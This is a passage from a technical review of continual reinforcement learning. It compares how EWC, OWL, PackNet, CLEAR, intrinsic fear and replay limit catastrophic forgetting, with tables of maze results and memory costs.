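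Recent comparisons disagree about how well EWC works. In *MEAL*, EWC and a related method kept forgetting low but slowed the learning of new tasks. In the parking experiment of *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most of the forgetting remained with EWC. Raising λ from 0.5 to 10 barely changed backward transfer, from −0.818 to −0.820, but reduced a measure of how much earlier tasks help with later ones from 0.067 to 0.031. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also found that EWC reduced PPO's forgetting but did not stop it. In CLEAR's Atari comparison, EWC did significantly worse than CLEAR.

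EWC looks more dependable in supervised learning. In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that it greatly reduced forgetting on altered images of handwritten digits but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* warns against relying on such results, because studies that test both settings tend to find less success in reinforcement learning.

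### Separate heads and modules

Kessler and colleagues gave reinforcement learning agents two tasks with conflicting goals, as they had with their digit-naming tasks. The agents had to hold a pendulum at +90° in one task and at −90° in the other, but they could not observe the goal. An agent with a shared replay buffer settled near 0°, which was wrong for both tasks.

The OWL method gives each task its own output layer, or *head*, on top of shared layers that EWC protects. It empties the replay buffer when the task changes. After training, the agent can choose a head without being told the task. It starts by choosing among all the heads with equal probability, then shifts towards those whose Q-values best predict the rewards it receives.

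The table shows final scores on two sets of five maze tasks, across ten training runs.

| Agent | Five SimpleCrossing mazes | Three SimpleCrossing mazes, two with locked doors |
|---|---|---|
| One head and a shared replay buffer | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| OWL, told which task it is in | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, choosing its own head | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without EWC, told which task it is in | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| A separate head and replay buffer for each task | 0.99 | 0.99 |

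Separate heads removed most of the conflict between tasks, and EWC helped preserve the shared layers. But agents that also kept the old data for each task did much better, which suggests that there was still a lot of forgetting in the shared layers with EWC.

Kessler and colleagues also tested the agents on 100 mazes they had never seen. OWL solved up to 40% of the single-wall mazes, about four times as many as the agent with shared replay. Picking heads at random worked about as well on these mazes, so having several policies to try probably mattered more than choosing well between them. This tests generalisation to new tasks, not whether an agent has kept a skill in states it stopped visiting.

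Other methods keep more of the network separate for each task. PackNet reserves some of the weights for each task and then freezes them. In *MEAL*, it had the highest average score at every difficulty level, forgot almost nothing, and harmed new learning less than EWC did. Adding new weights for each task can prevent forgetting completely, but the network grows with every task.

These methods suit tasks with clear boundaries. When an agent forgets part of a single game, it has no such boundary to show when it should switch to another head or which weights it should freeze. In the Atari restart experiment, the researchers had to choose the dividing point themselves.

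### What the methods cost

Replay can take far more memory than weight protection. If each frame is a grey image of 84 × 84 pixels at one byte per pixel, 450 million frames take about 3.2 terabytes and 5 million take 35 gigabytes. For a network with 2 million weights, EWC's two extra numbers per weight take about 16 megabytes per task, and a variant that combines the penalties keeps the total constant as tasks are added. A danger buffer is also small, since 1,000 catastrophes with a fear radius of 20 produce 20,000 states, or about 140 megabytes.

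| Method | What it stores | Effect on new learning | What someone must specify | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | Dangerous and safe states, plus a fear model | Faster in some games, but a risk of too much caution | What counts as a catastrophe | Reward and catastrophes from normal starts |
| CLEAR | Past steps and the network's old outputs | Little slowdown | Nothing about the tasks | Average reward on each task |
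| Restarts from failed episodes | Starting states | No gain in average reward | What counts as failure | Average reward, plus a map of value estimates |
| EWC | Old weights and their importance | Often slower | When a task ends | Average score on each task |
| OWL | A head for each task, plus EWC's data | Avoids conflicts between tasks | When the task changes during training | Success on each task and on new mazes |

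*ARROW* (2026) counts replay among the most effective methods but notes that storing complete histories takes a great deal of memory. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that protecting weights makes it harder for an agent to improve old skills with what it learns later.

CLEAR requires the least advance knowledge, but its random sample can miss rare states. Intrinsic fear retains the dangerous ones, but only if someone can define a catastrophe and the agent has already experienced it. Neither method preserves a rare but useful skill whose loss is not catastrophic, such as solving Sokoban in NetHack. Stored examples preserved that skill during fine-tuning, but the researchers had to know beforehand which levels mattered. Random actions at the start of training episodes require no such knowledge and helped the Amidar agent in unfamiliar states,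 but they reach only states that a few dozen random moves can produce.
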